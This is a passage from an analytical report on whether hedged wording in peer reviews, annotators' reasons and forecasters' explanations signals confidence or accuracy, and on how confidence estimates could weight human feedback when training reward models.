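The most confident reviewers wrote more than twice as many hedged sentences as the least confident, but their reviews were also more than twice as long. The share of hedged sentences hardly changed with confidence. If hedges mainly expressed doubt about the verdict, that share should have fallen steeply as confidence rose.

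The shares are rough because Wu and colleagues rounded their counts. An average of "2" could be from 1.5 to 2.5, so the true share could be 12% to 22% at confidence 1 and 16% to 21% at confidence 5, and it may have risen or fallen somewhat between the two. The sentence counts are also doubtful, since the researchers describe the same data as averaging only about 15 sentences per review. Their word counts don't have this problem, and the number of hedged sentences per 1,000 words doesn't fall steadily either.

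The classifier's mistakes are unlikely to have hidden a steep fall in hedging as confidence rises. Suppose it finds 70% of hedged sentences and wrongly flags 6% of the others, which would make it about 88% accurate. If the true share of hedged sentences fell from 25% at confidence 1 to 10% at confidence 5, the measured share would fall from 22% to 12%. The table would show about 3 hedged sentences in both rows, but it shows 2 and 5.

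### What counts as consistent

Wu and colleagues nevertheless conclude that reviewers' wording is highly consistent with their confidence scores, although in one part of their discussion they call the consistency moderate. They suggest that confident reviewers hedge more because they know the subject better and so write longer reviews. These reviewers may also be stricter, more aware of a study's limitations, and more careful to stay credible when they criticise it.

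All of this is plausible, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to read confidence from hedges. If experts hedge because they see more limitations, a program that treats hedges as signs of doubt will give their reviews too little weight. Wu and colleagues count more hedging as consistent both when reviewers are unsure and when they are confident, so it is hard to see what result they would count as inconsistent.

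Tact may also be part of the explanation. In hedged sentences, 61% of the opinions were negative at confidence 1, compared with 71% at confidence 5. Reviewers soften bad news, and *Decoupling Scores and Text* (2026) reports that even reviews of rejected papers contain more positive than negative words. But Wu and colleagues don't give the same percentages for sentences without hedges, so confident reviewers may have been more negative throughout.

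Some evidence suggests that confident reviewers were more critical. In a statistical model that controlled for the topics of the hedged comments, each extra point of confidence was associated with about 11% lower odds that the conference accepted the paper. If confident reviewers had more bad news to soften, the extra hedging could cancel out a real tendency to hedge less when sure. A better test would compare reviews that gave the same verdict.

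### "Seems", "would" and "understand"

Some hedges may reflect confidence better than others. Wu and colleagues list the ten most common words from their hedge list at each confidence level. These are some of the percentages, with a dash where a word wasn't in the top ten:

| Word | Confidence 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "seems" | 11% | 9% | 7% | 8% | 6% |
| "would" | 16% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
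| "if" | 10% | 11% | 11% | 12% | 11% |
| "should" | 6% | 8% | 8% | 10% | – |
| "think" | – | 7% | 6% | 6% | – |
| "understand" | 8% | – | – | – | – |

"Seems" became relatively less common as confidence rose, while "would" stayed level. This makes sense because a reviewer who writes "it would help to test a larger model" is making a suggestion and may have no doubt about it.

The figures in each column appear to be shares of the ten words' combined use rather than rates, since they add up to roughly 100%. Suppose unsure reviewers use the ten words 20 times per 1,000 words and confident reviewers use theirs 37 times. "Seems" would then appear about 2.2 times per 1,000 words in both groups, even though its share is 11% for unsure reviewers and 6% for confident ones.

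Wu and colleagues' interpretation of these words is hard to accept. They describe "should" and "if" as more frequent in low-confidence reviews, but the share of "should" rose from confidence 1 to 4 and that of "if" barely changed. They also treat "think" as a sign of assertive language in confident reviews, but "I think" is normally a hedge, and "think" wasn't in the top ten at confidence 5.

"Understand" is more promising. It was in the top ten only at confidence 1, perhaps because those reviewers wrote sentences such as "I did not understand the proof". A reviewer who writes that is stating directly what they don't know, whereas "seems" could be tact. But the counts don't include the surrounding words, so "understand" could also have come from sentences such as "the paper is easy to understand".

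### One score for many judgments

A review contains many judgments, but the reviewer gives only one confidence score. In an example that Wu and colleagues consider a mismatch, a reviewer who chose the highest confidence score wrote "I think the paper is clear and easy to follow", remarked that the running time of one method "seems exponential", and suggested that further experiments "may make the argument stronger".

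These hedges don't necessarily conflict with the score. The reviewer rated the paper just above the acceptance threshold, and could be certain of that rating while being unsure about the running time. "May make the argument stronger" is advice, and the reviewer can't know how experiments nobody has run will turn out.

This could also explain why the share of hedged sentences stays level. A confident reviewer who writes 27 sentences probably covers more minor points than an unsure one who writes 12, and may be less sure of those points than of the verdict. To find out, a conference could ask reviewers to rate their confidence in each criticism. With existing reviews, researchers could look only at sentences about the overall recommendation, such as "I lean towards rejection".

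### Which is wrong, the score or the wording?

*HedgePeer* describes the scores as often biased or badly calibrated, which would be a reason not to use them as a standard at all. If this is right, a mismatch between the score and the wording might mean that the score is wrong.

Random errors in the scores would weaken any relationship with hedging. Suppose hedging correlates with felt confidence at −0.5, and felt confidence correlates with the score at 0.7. If the errors in hedging and in the score are unrelated, hedging will correlate with the score at −0.5 × 0.7 = −0.35, which is easy to detect in 34,000 reviews. For the correlation to shrink to −0.05, felt confidence would have to correlate with the score at only 0.1.

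The scores are probably better than that, since they are related to how people review. Besides the difference in length, *Reviewer self‐reported confidence and evaluation breadth/depth in open peer review* finds that more confident reviewers cover fewer aspects of a paper but discuss them in more detail.

Bias is harder to dismiss. The highest score requires a reviewer to be "absolutely certain" and "very familiar with the relevant literature". A mathematician who spots a fatal error in a proof but doesn't know the field can't honestly choose it. The score therefore measures a mixture of confidence and expertise. If experts hedge more for reasons other than doubt, as Wu and colleagues suggest, that mixture could hide a real link between hedging and doubt.

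We can compare the confidence score with the wording by checking which better predicts what reviewers do next. Wu and colleagues mention a 2019 dataset by Gao and colleagues that records how reviewers changed their ratings after the authors replied. If reviewers who hedged were more likely to change their ratings than others with the same confidence score, their hedges would reflect doubt that the score missed. The test is imperfect because some reviewers are too stubborn to change a rating, but it doesn't depend on anyone's description of their own confidence.

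### Predicting confidence from the whole review

A program can learn to predict the confidence score from everything in a review, rather than from a count of hedges. Bharti, Ghoshal and colleagues (2022), in *How Confident Was Your Reviewer?*, tried this with about 11,500 ICLR reviews from 2018, 2019 and 2021. They compared three standard statistical methods (linear regression, a decision tree and support vector regression) with BERT, a language model from 2018, and a version of BERT with added layers to pick up patterns in nearby words and across longer passages.

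The fifth method beat the others by a wide margin, and removing either set of added layers made it worse. Bharti and colleagues also trained it on one year's reviews and tested it on another's. They suggest using it to help conference organizers with borderline papers.

The most important comparison for such a program is with one that ignores the text. Most reviewers choose 3 or 4, so constant guessing does quite well. Suppose 5% of reviewers choose 2, 30% choose 3, 50% choose 4 and 15% choose 5. A program that always answers 4 is then right half the time, and its average error is

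0.05 × 2 + 0.30 × 1 + 0.50 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 = 0.55 points.

An average error of 0.5 on a five-point scale would mean that the program had learned almost nothing about confidence from the text, even though the error would seem small.

*NLP Review Scorer* (2019), an older tool that uses BERT to predict both a paper's rating and the reviewer's confidence, shows how this can happen. Its developer calls it "only a toy" and found the confidence predictions "not that accurate". One of the two sample reviews says that the paper "should be definitely accepted or I will be angry", and the other says that the idea was trivial and the paper should be rejected. Neither contains a hedge, yet the predicted confidence scores were 3.8 and 4.0, close to the average reviewer's. The predicted ratings were 4.5 and 1.4, so the tool distinguished praise from criticism much better than it detected how certain a reviewer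 sounded.

Even an accurate program might not be using hedges. It could do fairly well from length alone, since reviews at confidence 5 were about twice as long as those at confidence 1. It could also use the topic. In Wu and colleagues' data, 27% of the opinions in hedged sentences at confidence 1 were about the clarity of the writing, compared with 18% at confidence 5. The share about comparisons with earlier research rose from 3% to 8%, presumably because a reviewer has to know that research to discuss it.

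Researchers could measure what the hedges contribute by deleting them from every review, retraining the program and seeing how much worse it performs. If it performs about as well, it is recognising expertise, which may be useful to a conference but is not the same as confidence in a particular judgment.

### Confidence and disagreement among annotators

Annotators' reasons avoid some of these problems because they are short, usually explain a single choice, and don't risk offending an author. The best available dataset for studying them is VariNLI-VE, which Riedler, Orth and colleagues built to study disagreement (*In the Eye of the Beholder*, 2026).

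The researchers gave annotators a short description of a scene and a statement about it. Annotators decided whether the statement was definitely true, definitely false, or impossible to judge from the description. They wrote a sentence explaining why and rated their confidence from 1 to 6. Later, the same annotators judged the same statement with the original photograph in place of the description. There were 225 statements, two versions of each, and five annotators per statement, which produced 2,250 judgments, each with a reason and a confidence rating from the same person.

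The table shows average confidence according to how the five annotators split. The number of statements is in brackets.

| How the five annotators split | Description | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| All agreed | 5.39 (105) | 5.41 (92) |
| Four to one | 4.94 (68) | 5.00 (68) |
| Three to two | 4.67 (39) | 4.76 (46) |
| Three, one and one | 4.82 (9) | 4.69 (11) |
| Two, two and one | 4.75 (4) | 4.62 (8) |

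Annotators were less confident about statements that divided them, so their ratings aren't arbitrary. If the average confidence ratings for individual statements follow bell curves, a statement everyone agreed on would have a higher average about 83% of the time than one that split annotators three to two.

But annotators remained fairly confident even when they disagreed. For one statement, five annotators judged whether a dog playing with a football was happy. Two said it was, because a playing dog is most likely happy, and three said nobody could tell. All five kept their answers when they saw the photograph. They seem to have disagreed about how much one may assume, and each could be sure of their own view.

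Disagreement is therefore a poor substitute for asking people how confident they are, though developers sometimes use it that way. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, excluded 22% of their comparisons of AI answers because the annotators' ratings averaged about zero, which the researchers took to indicate "low-confidence preferences". But ratings could average about zero even if every annotator was certain, for example if two found one answer slightly better and a third found the other slightly better.

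The averages in the table also don't show whether the majority was more confident than the minority. An average of 4.67 could come from a majority of three people at 5 and a minority of two at about 4.2, or from five people who were equally sure. Weighting votes by confidence would strengthen the majority in the first case and change nothing in the second.

In *Emotion Ratings* (2021), one annotator saw an emotion in 11 sentences where another saw none. The first annotator rated their confidence at 1 or 2 every time, never at the highest level. These ratings show doubt that a vote count would miss, because it would weigh both annotators equally.

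### Has anyone compared the reasons with the ratings?

Riedler and colleagues analysed the written reasons but did not look for hedges. They compared 850 pairs of reasons, each pair given by one annotator for the same statement, once for the description and once for the photograph, to see whether the answer and reasoning had changed. In 157 pairs, the annotator gave the same answer for a different reason.

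No published study appears to have compared the wording of annotators' reasons with the annotators' own confidence ratings. Several datasets come close but lack one of the two:

- In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), four annotators rated how certain they were about each of 1,000 texts, but GPT-5 wrote the explanations.
- For *HL Dataset* (2023), people wrote rationales for what was happening in pictures, but the confidence scores came from other people who judged what they had written.
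- *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments* (2023) uses annotators' explanations to adjust their ratings of answers, without any measure of the annotators' confidence.
- *HelpSteer2-Preference* has human-written reasons and a rating of how much better one answer is, which measures strength of preference.

Researchers have usually found out how confident annotators are by asking them. *Subjective Logic Encodings* (2025) mentions adding a question about confidence or letting annotators divide probability among the possible labels. With a rating available, researchers had little reason to look for confidence in the wording. But someone who has only the written reasons needs to know whether the wording could replace the rating, and VariNLI-VE could help answer that.

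### How to test it

The first step would be to find the hedges, and a short word list like the one in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* is a reasonable start. That list ignores a marker if "not" or another negative word appears in the three words before it. This keeps "not clearly" from counting as a booster, but it doesn't count as a hedge either, so the doubt isn't recorded. The list also omits "I think" and "hard to say", which annotators are likely to use. People could check all 2,250 short reasons by hand in about 38 hours, at one minute each.

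The checkers would be needed because a hedge in this task can be part of the reason for an answer. One annotator judged that a statement was impossible to verify and explained, "They could be in Colorado". The annotator may be completely certain that the description doesn't reveal the location. Most of the descriptions led to this answer, so a program that counted every "could" and "might" would mostly measure which answer people had chosen. The checkers should therefore mark only hedges that apply to the choice itself, as in "I think this is false".

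The next step would be to compare each person with themselves. Suppose an annotator gives the same answer for the description and the photograph, but is more confident about one of them. If hedges express doubt, they should appear more often in the reason for the less confident judgment. This comparison controls for people's different hedging habits, and because the answer is the same both times, it also removes most of the problem with "could". Riedler and colleagues' analysis includes at least 391 pairs with the same answer, though confidence will have differed in only some of them.

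As an invented example, suppose that 60 of these pairs differed in confidence and had a hedge in only one of the two reasons. If hedging were unrelated to confidence, the hedge would be in the less confident reason about 30 times. A count of 42 would be strong evidence of a link, since a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about three times in a thousand, while a count of 33 would be no evidence of one.

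A second analysis could use all 2,250 judgments to estimate how much a hedge tells us:

*c* = *a* + *q* + *b* × *h* + *k* × *n* + *e*

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *c* | The annotator's confidence rating, from 1 to 6 |
| *a* | How confident this annotator usually is |
| *q* | How much easier or harder this item is than others |
| *h* | 1 if the reason contains a hedge about the choice, and 0 if not |
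| *b* | The change in confidence that goes with such a hedge |
| *n* | 1 if the annotator answered "impossible to judge", and 0 if not |
| *k* | The change in confidence that goes with that answer |
| *e* | Everything else |

If *b* were −0.6, a hedge would mean that the annotator was 0.6 points less confident than otherwise expected for that person, item and answer. If a fifth of the reasons contained a hedge and *e* had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, the estimate of *b* would probably be within about 0.1 of the true value, as long as *b* were similar for everyone. Annotators averaged about 107 judgments each, so researchers could also check whether *b* differs from person to person.

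A clear value of *b* would not be enough to show that hedges can replace ratings. Researchers should also predict the confidence of annotators whose ratings the program has never seen, and compare the predictions with a constant guess. Average confidence in VariNLI-VE is about 5.1 out of 6 for both descriptions and photographs, so a constant guess of 5 would be hard to beat.

The results might not apply to paid annotators either. Riedler and colleagues recruited 22 people for VariNLI-VE and later removed one for poor performance. Fourteen of the 22 were master's students in computer science, and the rest were researchers, including three of the paper's authors. Most were not native speakers of English.

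The form may also have reduced hedging. Annotators could see the confidence question below the space for their reason, so they could record their doubts there and leave them out of the reason. Researchers could test this by removing the confidence question for a random half of the annotators and comparing how often the two groups hedge about the same items. If the group without the question hedged more, and mainly on items about which the other group reported low confidence, that would be good evidence that people use hedges to express doubt when they have no other way to record it.

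## Hedging and accuracy in forecasters' written reasons

Even if a hedge showed exactly how sure a writer felt, it might be a poor guide to whether the writer was right. Forecasting is a good place to check this because most forecasts can eventually be compared with what happened. In forecasting tournaments, people estimate the probability of an event and often write a few sentences explaining their estimate. If hedges are a sign of error, forecasts with hedged explanations should be less accurate. Some are, but the most accurate forecasters can also be the ones who hedge most.

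### Scoring a forecast

One question on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was whether Kim Jong Un would visit Seoul before October 2019. A user put the chance at 5% and explained that no North Korean leader had been there since the partition of Korea. Researchers usually score such forecasts with the Brier score,

(1 ÷ *N*) × Σ (*f* − *o*)²,

where *f* is the forecast probability, *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and *N* is the number of forecasts. Lower scores are better. The 5% forecast scores 0.05² = 0.0025 if Kim stays away and 0.95² = 0.9025 if he visits. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

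The Brier score rewards caution when the future really is uncertain. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, and two forecasters expect it.

| Forecast | Score if it happens (70%) | Score if it doesn't (30%) | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.21 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 0.30 |

The two forecasters back the right outcome equally often, but the cautious one gets the better score. An annotator who has to choose between two answers can't gain anything by being cautious, because the choice is either right or wrong. So if accurate forecasters hedge more, part of the reason may be that tournaments reward moderate probabilities, which call for moderate words.

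Scores also depend on which questions people choose. Zong, Ritter and Hovy (2020), in *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text*, adjusted for this by subtracting the question's average from each score and dividing by the question's standard deviation. Suppose forecasters average 0.02 on an easy question, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and 0.35 on a hard one, with a standard deviation of 0.10. A score of 0.04 on the easy question is one standard deviation worse than average, while 0.25 on the hard question is one standard deviation better.

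### Do accurate forecasters hedge more?

Zong and colleagues analysed 55,099 forecasts with explanations, made by 2,284 Good Judgment Open users on 441 yes-or-no questions. They ranked the users by adjusted score and found that the best 500 wrote a higher share of uncertain sentences than the worst 500. They reported significance levels for this comparison but not the size of the difference.

The program that labelled the sentences may have marked some confident ones as uncertain. It had done very well on the Wikipedia sentences from the CoNLL-2010 competition, where even "clearly" can count as uncertain. But the best forecasters also used more words from a standard list of tentative words, such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "seems", so the labels are unlikely to explain the whole result.

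A different program learned which three-word phrases distinguished the best forecasters from the worst. "It seems unlikely" and "it is likely" pointed to the best, while "it will be" and "there will be" pointed to the worst. These phrases describe how likely the event is, not how sure the forecaster is of the estimate. Someone who writes "it seems unlikely" beside a forecast of 5% is stating the number in words, and may be quite sure that 5% is about right.

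Evidence from other tournaments only partly supports the idea that accurate forecasters hedge more. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues measured tentative words in two datasets. The first covers 485 online workers in a 2019 tournament. The second comes from the Good Judgment Project, which won a four-season US government tournament that ended in 2015, and it counts each person once for every year they took part, for a total of 1,948 forecaster-years. The table shows how strongly three features of forecasters' explanations correlated with their accuracy.

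| Feature of the explanations | Online workers | Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Tentative words | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Comparisons with similar past cases | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Weighing of opposing considerations | 0.20 | 0.28 |

A correlation of 0.17 accounts for about 3% of the variation in accuracy, and the correlation of 0.03 was not significantly different from zero. The other two features were much more reliably associated with accuracy. One forecaster, for example, made a past comparison when answering a question about North Korean missiles by noting when the last medium-range launch had taken place. That sentence needs no hedge, and it gives a reader a better reason to trust the forecast than "perhaps" would.

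The Good Judgment Project also assigned people at random to training or to teams, so Karvetski and colleagues could see how hedging changed when accuracy improved. Training raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations and lowered the share of tentative words by 0.41 percentage points, from about 5.5%. Teamwork raised accuracy by 0.18 standard deviations but also raised the share of tentative words by 0.19 points. People can therefore become more accurate while hedging either less or more.

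### Accurate and inaccurate forecasts by the same analyst

These results compare the accuracy of different people. Someone reading feedback may instead want to know whether a particular writer's hedged judgments are less accurate than their plain ones. Zong and colleagues studied this using 19 financial analysts, each of whom had made at least 100 forecasts of companies' earnings per share.

The researchers measured each error as a fraction of the true figure, so a forecast of $2.20 per share for a company that earned $2.00 has an error of 0.1. A few errors were enormous, such as an error of 164 when one analyst forecast $1.63 per share for a company that lost one cent. The researchers left out the largest tenth of errors when they calculated each analyst's average and standard deviation, then expressed every error relative to what was normal for that analyst.

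Finally, they compared the 4,000 most accurate forecasts with the 4,000 least accurate. This time, the accurate forecasts came with fewer uncertain sentences. These analysts tended to be less accurate than usual when they hedged more than usual.

The evidence has two weaknesses. Tentative words distinguished the best users of Good Judgment Open, but they do not appear among the significant differences for analysts. The errors were also not adjusted for the fact that some companies are harder to predict than others. If analysts hedge more about volatile companies, their hedges do signal likely error, but perhaps only by showing which companies are volatile. A reader who already knew that would learn little from the hedges.

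Zong and colleagues suggested that both results could be true. Skilled forecasters might hedge more than unskilled ones, while each forecaster is less accurate when hedging more. When they tested this, analysts who hedged more did have smaller errors on average, but the correlation between hedging and error was −0.24. With 19 people, a correlation needs to be about 0.46 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the idea is plausible but these data can't confirm it. The two results also come from different people doing different work, so the setting could explain why they are opposite.

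### How the direction can reverse

The two results are compatible. Suppose Nora is a skilled annotator who hedges often, and Paul is a less skilled one who rarely hedges. Each makes 100 checkable judgments.

| Writer | Hedged judgments | Right when hedged | Plain judgments | Right when plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 40 | 32 (80%) | 60 | 54 (90%) |
| Paul | 10 | 5 (50%) | 90 | 54 (60%) |
| Both | 50 | 37 (74%) | 150 | 108 (72%) |

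Both writers are right 10 percentage points less often when they hedge, but when their judgments are pooled, the hedged ones are right slightly more often. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because Nora, the more accurate writer, wrote 80% of the hedged judgments but only 40% of the plain ones, so a hedge is partly a sign that Nora wrote the judgment.

The pooled difference is a weighted average of the within-person and between-person effects. Each person's accuracy is 10 percentage points lower when they hedge. Nora hedges 30 points more often than Paul and is right 27 points more often (86% against 59%), so the between-person effect is a rise of 90 points in accuracy for a change from never hedging to always hedging.

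The weights depend on where the variation in hedging comes from. A quarter of all the judgments are hedged, so the total variance is 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Nora's and Paul's rates are each 15 points from that average, so the variance between them is 0.15² = 0.0225, or 12% of the total. The remaining 88% is within each person. The pooled difference is therefore

0.88 × (−10) + 0.12 × 90 = −8.8 + 10.8 = 2 points.

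Only 12% of the variation is between people, but that is enough to reverse the result because Nora and Paul differ so much in skill. A program trained on the pooled data would treat hedges as a weak sign of accuracy, which would be wrong for both writers.

Comparing each person's hedged judgments with their own plain ones avoids this problem, but one person's record is usually too short. In Nora's 100 judgments, the 10-point gap has a standard error of about 7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. With 50 people like Nora, the average gap would have a standard error of about 1 point. That average still wouldn't show whether any particular annotator follows the pattern.

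Skilled people don't always hedge more. Eyewitnesses who sounded unsure were right less often, even though the comparison was entirely between people, since each witness made only one identification. A developer can't assume that pooling judgments from different people will or won't reverse the relationship between hedging and accuracy.

### Different hedges in 55,000 forecasts

A single count of hedges can also combine phrases that point in opposite directions. In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-4o to look for sixty patterns of reasoning in 55,463 explanations from the Good Judgment Project. Several patterns involve hedging or overconfidence. The model scored each pattern 0 if absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present.

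The researchers measured accuracy in two ways. For a single forecast, they compared its Brier score with that of the median of up to 11 forecasts that other people had just made on the same question. For a forecaster, they averaged adjusted scores over a season. Their model then estimated how accuracy changed with each pattern when the other patterns and the length of the explanation stayed the same. These are the changes for an increase of one standard deviation in a pattern, with positive numbers meaning better accuracy:

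| Pattern | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Speculating with words like "could" or "might" | −0.009 | −0.033 |
| Extreme confidence, such as saying an event "will" happen | −0.024 | −0.019 |
| Calling an outcome inevitable or impossible | +0.017 | +0.046 |
| Complaining that the situation is too complex to forecast | 0.000 | +0.019 |
| Admitting that the forecast is mainly a guess | +0.003 | +0.007 |

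The columns use different units, so numbers can be compared only within a column. The column for single forecasts is in Brier score points. The average forecast scored about 0.04 worse than the median of the forecasts before it, so 0.009 is a small effect.

Speculation went with lower accuracy in both columns, which seems to contradict the finding that the best users of Good Judgment Open hedge more. But the researchers used GPT-4o to detect speculation about what might happen, which differs from qualifying a conclusion. A forecaster who writes "the army might step in" raises a possibility without estimating its likelihood, while one who writes "a coup seems unlikely" gives an estimate. The researchers also tried the older count of tentative words, which had a weight of only −0.001 for single forecasts and which their method dropped for forecasters.

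Forecasters who complained more often about complexity were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.12, although the researchers had expected them to be less accurate. This is possibly because people who notice how complicated a situation is avoid extreme probabilities. For single forecasts, the complaints were not associated with accuracy once the model took the other patterns into account.

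Extreme confidence has a negative coefficient and claims of inevitability have a positive one, although the two sound alike. The model estimates each while holding the other constant, so the negative coefficient applies only to confidence beyond what usually accompanies a claim that something is inevitable or impossible. Such claims are often justified, for example when a question is about to close and the event would take months to arrange, and hedging would then make the forecast worse.

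However, the scores don't isolate the effect of wording. GPT-4o received each forecaster's probability along with the explanation, so it could have identified extreme confidence from a 99% forecast alone. A cleaner test would hide the probability from the model and compare hedged and plain explanations for forecasts with the same probability on the same question. Any remaining difference in accuracy would show what the hedge adds beyond the stated probability.

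One of the strongest signs of accuracy was a match between the explanation and the forecast (+0.025 for single forecasts and +0.054 for forecasters). To match, the explanation had to favour the same outcome as the forecast and express a similar degree of uncertainty. "It could go either way" would match 50% but not 95%. This suggests that hedging at the right time matters more than hedging a lot. But mismatches also include plain mistakes, such as typing 90% after arguing that an event is unlikely, which would produce very poor scores regardless of hedging.

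Predictions based on all sixty patterns together, after the researchers dropped those that almost never appeared, correlated with accuracy at 0.19 for single forecasts and 0.51 for forecasters. Much of the gap comes from luck. A sensible forecast of 10% looks bad one time in ten, and this averages out only over many forecasts. An explanation can therefore be quite a good guide to a person's skill but a poor guide to whether their next judgment is right.

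Human readers paid little attention to overconfidence. Other forecasters rated 5,190 of the explanations for usefulness without seeing the probabilities. Extreme confidence had the largest weight in predicting the accuracy of these forecasts, but almost none in predicting the ratings. Readers gave much higher ratings to longer explanations, although length was nearly unrelated to accuracy.

### Hedged words beside a firm number

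Hedged text can also contain information that the writer left out of the numerical forecast. Xiao and Zang (2025), in *Vague Knowledge*, examined 209,723 analyst reports on large American companies from 1995 to 2012. Each report included a revised earnings forecast. On average, 38% of the sentences contained a hedging word or phrase, although the broad list included "some", "many" and "often" as well as "might" and "we believe".

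Their main measure was tone, the share of positive sentences minus the share of negative ones. They compared tone with forecast error, which was the forecast minus actual earnings, so a positive error means the forecast was too high.

Analysts who wrote more optimistically tended to forecast too low, and those who wrote more pessimistically tended to forecast too high, as if they had put only part of the good or bad news they had in mind into the number. When tone was one standard deviation more optimistic, the forecast error (forecast minus actual) was lower by 6% of its standard deviation. The effect is small, but it also appeared when Xiao and Zang compared reports by the same analyst on the same company.

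They then split each analyst's reports at that analyst's median vagueness, measured either by the share of sentences with a hedging word or by the share without a dollar or percent sign. By either measure, tone had two to almost three times as much power to predict the error in the vaguer reports as in the rest. Xiao and Zang conclude that analysts use words for things they know only roughly and can't responsibly turn into a figure, such as the effect of a new chief executive.

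They assume that analysts want to give their institutional clients honest information. If analysts instead kept their numbers close to everyone else's to be safe and hinted at their real views in the text, the results could look much the same. Either way, the text would contain information that the number lacks.

This is different from finding that hedged forecasts have larger errors. Suppose an analyst forecasts earnings of $2.00 for each of two companies, and fills both reports with "we believe" and "might". The company with the upbeat report earns $2.04, and the one with the gloomy report earns $1.96. The errors are −$0.04 and +$0.04, so they average zero, and the hedges don't show which forecast was too low. A reader would have to notice what the analyst was hopeful or worried about, and a program that only counted hedges wouldn't detect that.

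## Turning hedges into weights on feedback

A developer can use an estimate of each annotator's confidence in several ways, and two common ones can push a model in opposite directions. All of them rely on the estimate being accurate, which is risky when the estimate comes from hedges.

### Four formulas

Developers train a model by adjusting it to reduce its loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the training labels. Suppose the model gives Answer A a probability *p* of being better than Answer B, and *y* is 1 if the annotator chose A and 0 if they chose B. The usual loss for that judgment is

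−[*y* × ln *p* + (1 − *y*) × ln(1 − *p*)].

The simplest method is to multiply this loss by a weight, so that a judgment with a weight of 0.2 has a fifth of the usual influence. This assumes that a doubtful choice of A is weaker evidence for A. If *c* is the annotator's confidence, a weight of 2*c* − 1 makes more sense than *c* itself, because someone who is 50% sure which of two answers is better is guessing, and a guess should have no influence. This weight is 0 at 50% confidence, 0.2 at 60% and 0.9 at 95%.

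The developer can instead use a soft label, a training target that spreads probability over several answers. If the annotator chose A with 60% confidence, the developer replaces *y* = 1 with *y* = 0.6, and the loss is smallest when the model also gives A a probability of 60%. This assumes that the annotator's confidence is well calibrated and that the model should be as unsure as the annotator.

A weighted loss and a soft label can push the model in opposite directions. If the model already gives A a 90% chance of being better, a weighted loss slowly pushes that number towards 100%, while a soft label of 0.6 pulls it down towards 60%. If the reviewer wrote "I think A is better" only to be polite, the weighted loss makes too little use of good evidence, but the soft label trains the model to be less sure than the reviewer was.

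A reward model gives each answer a score, *r*(A) or *r*(B), and the difference between the scores determines the probability that A is better:

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^(*r*(B) − *r*(A))).

Developers can soften such a pairwise preference by putting this *p* into the same loss with *y* = *c*. The loss is then smallest when the scores differ by ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)), which is 0.41 at 60% confidence and 2.94 at 95%. This assumes that doubt about which answer is better means the answers are close in quality. But an annotator with only a hunch about which drug dose is safe would train the reward model to score the safe and dangerous doses almost equally.

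Developers often get a soft target by counting votes instead. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) uses the share of annotators who preferred answer B as the target for a language model that judges answers. This share doesn't measure how confident the annotators are. If five people all choose B but each is only 60% sure, the share is still 100%.

A developer can combine several annotators' judgments into one verdict by adding log-odds. Each annotator contributes ln(*c* ÷ (1 − *c*)) to the answer they chose, and the answer with the higher total wins. This assumes that each *c* is the true probability that the annotator is right, that the two answers were equally likely to be better beforehand, and that the annotators make their mistakes independently.

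### Two "maybes" against one "clearly"

Suppose two annotators write "maybe A" and a third writes "clearly B". The developer's table puts "maybe" at 60% and "clearly" at 95%. The total for A is 2 × ln(0.6 ÷ 0.4) = 0.81 and the total for B is ln(0.95 ÷ 0.05) = 2.94. B has the higher total, and the formula gives it an 89% chance of being the better answer.

Now suppose the developer looks up how these people did on earlier items with known answers. The first two write "maybe" to be polite, and are right 80% of the time when they do. The third writes "clearly" about everything and is right 70% of the time. The totals become 2 × ln(0.8 ÷ 0.2) = 2.77 for A and ln(0.7 ÷ 0.3) = 0.85 for B, so A wins, with a probability of 87%.

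It takes both corrections to change the winner:

| | "Clearly" counts as 95% | "Clearly" counts as 70% |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe" counts as 60% | B wins, 2.94 to 0.81 | B wins, 0.85 to 0.81 |
| "Maybe" counts as 80% | B wins, 2.94 to 2.77 | A wins, 2.77 to 0.85 |

A developer who discovered that "clearly" meant little, but still took "maybe" at face value, would narrowly reach the wrong verdict. A simple vote would have correctly chosen A without any adjustment for wording.

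The independence assumption also matters, because if the two people who chose A both relied on the same website, they may be right or wrong together. In the extreme case, they count as one person, and the chance that A is better falls from 87% to 63%. Statistical models can account for this kind of correlation. *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models* (2024) uses a model to combine simple rules for guessing which answer people preferred, such as choosing the longer one, and weights each rule by its accuracy and its correlations with the others. A developer could treat annotators the same way if enough of them had judged the same items.

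### Shrinking weak estimates

Developers rarely know each annotator's record so well. When the evidence is weak, they should move each estimate towards the average. Suppose annotators' confidence averages 75%, with a standard deviation of 15 points, and a program's estimates from hedges have the same average and spread. If the estimates correlate with real confidence at *r* = 0.3, they explain only 0.3² = 9% of its variance, and the best straight-line prediction is

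average + *r* × (program's estimate − average).

When the program's estimate is 45%, this gives 75 + 0.3 × (45 − 75) = 66%. The annotator's real confidence will still typically be about 14 points away from that, which is hardly better than the 15 points from ignoring the hedges and always answering 75%.

For the three annotators, shrinkage turns 60% for "maybe" into 70.5% and 95% for "clearly" into 81%. The totals are then 1.74 for A and 1.45 for B, so A wins without anyone checking the annotators' records. Even if the program had scored both "maybes" at 50%, A would still have won, by 1.46 to 1.45. With a signal this weak, one firm annotator can hardly ever outvote two hesitant ones, so the hedges mainly break ties.

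A developer who skips this step can lose a lot of data. Suppose the hedges contain no information at all, and the developer gives half of the judgments a weight of 0.2 and the other half 0.9. For estimating an average, the size of the weighted sample relative to an unweighted one is

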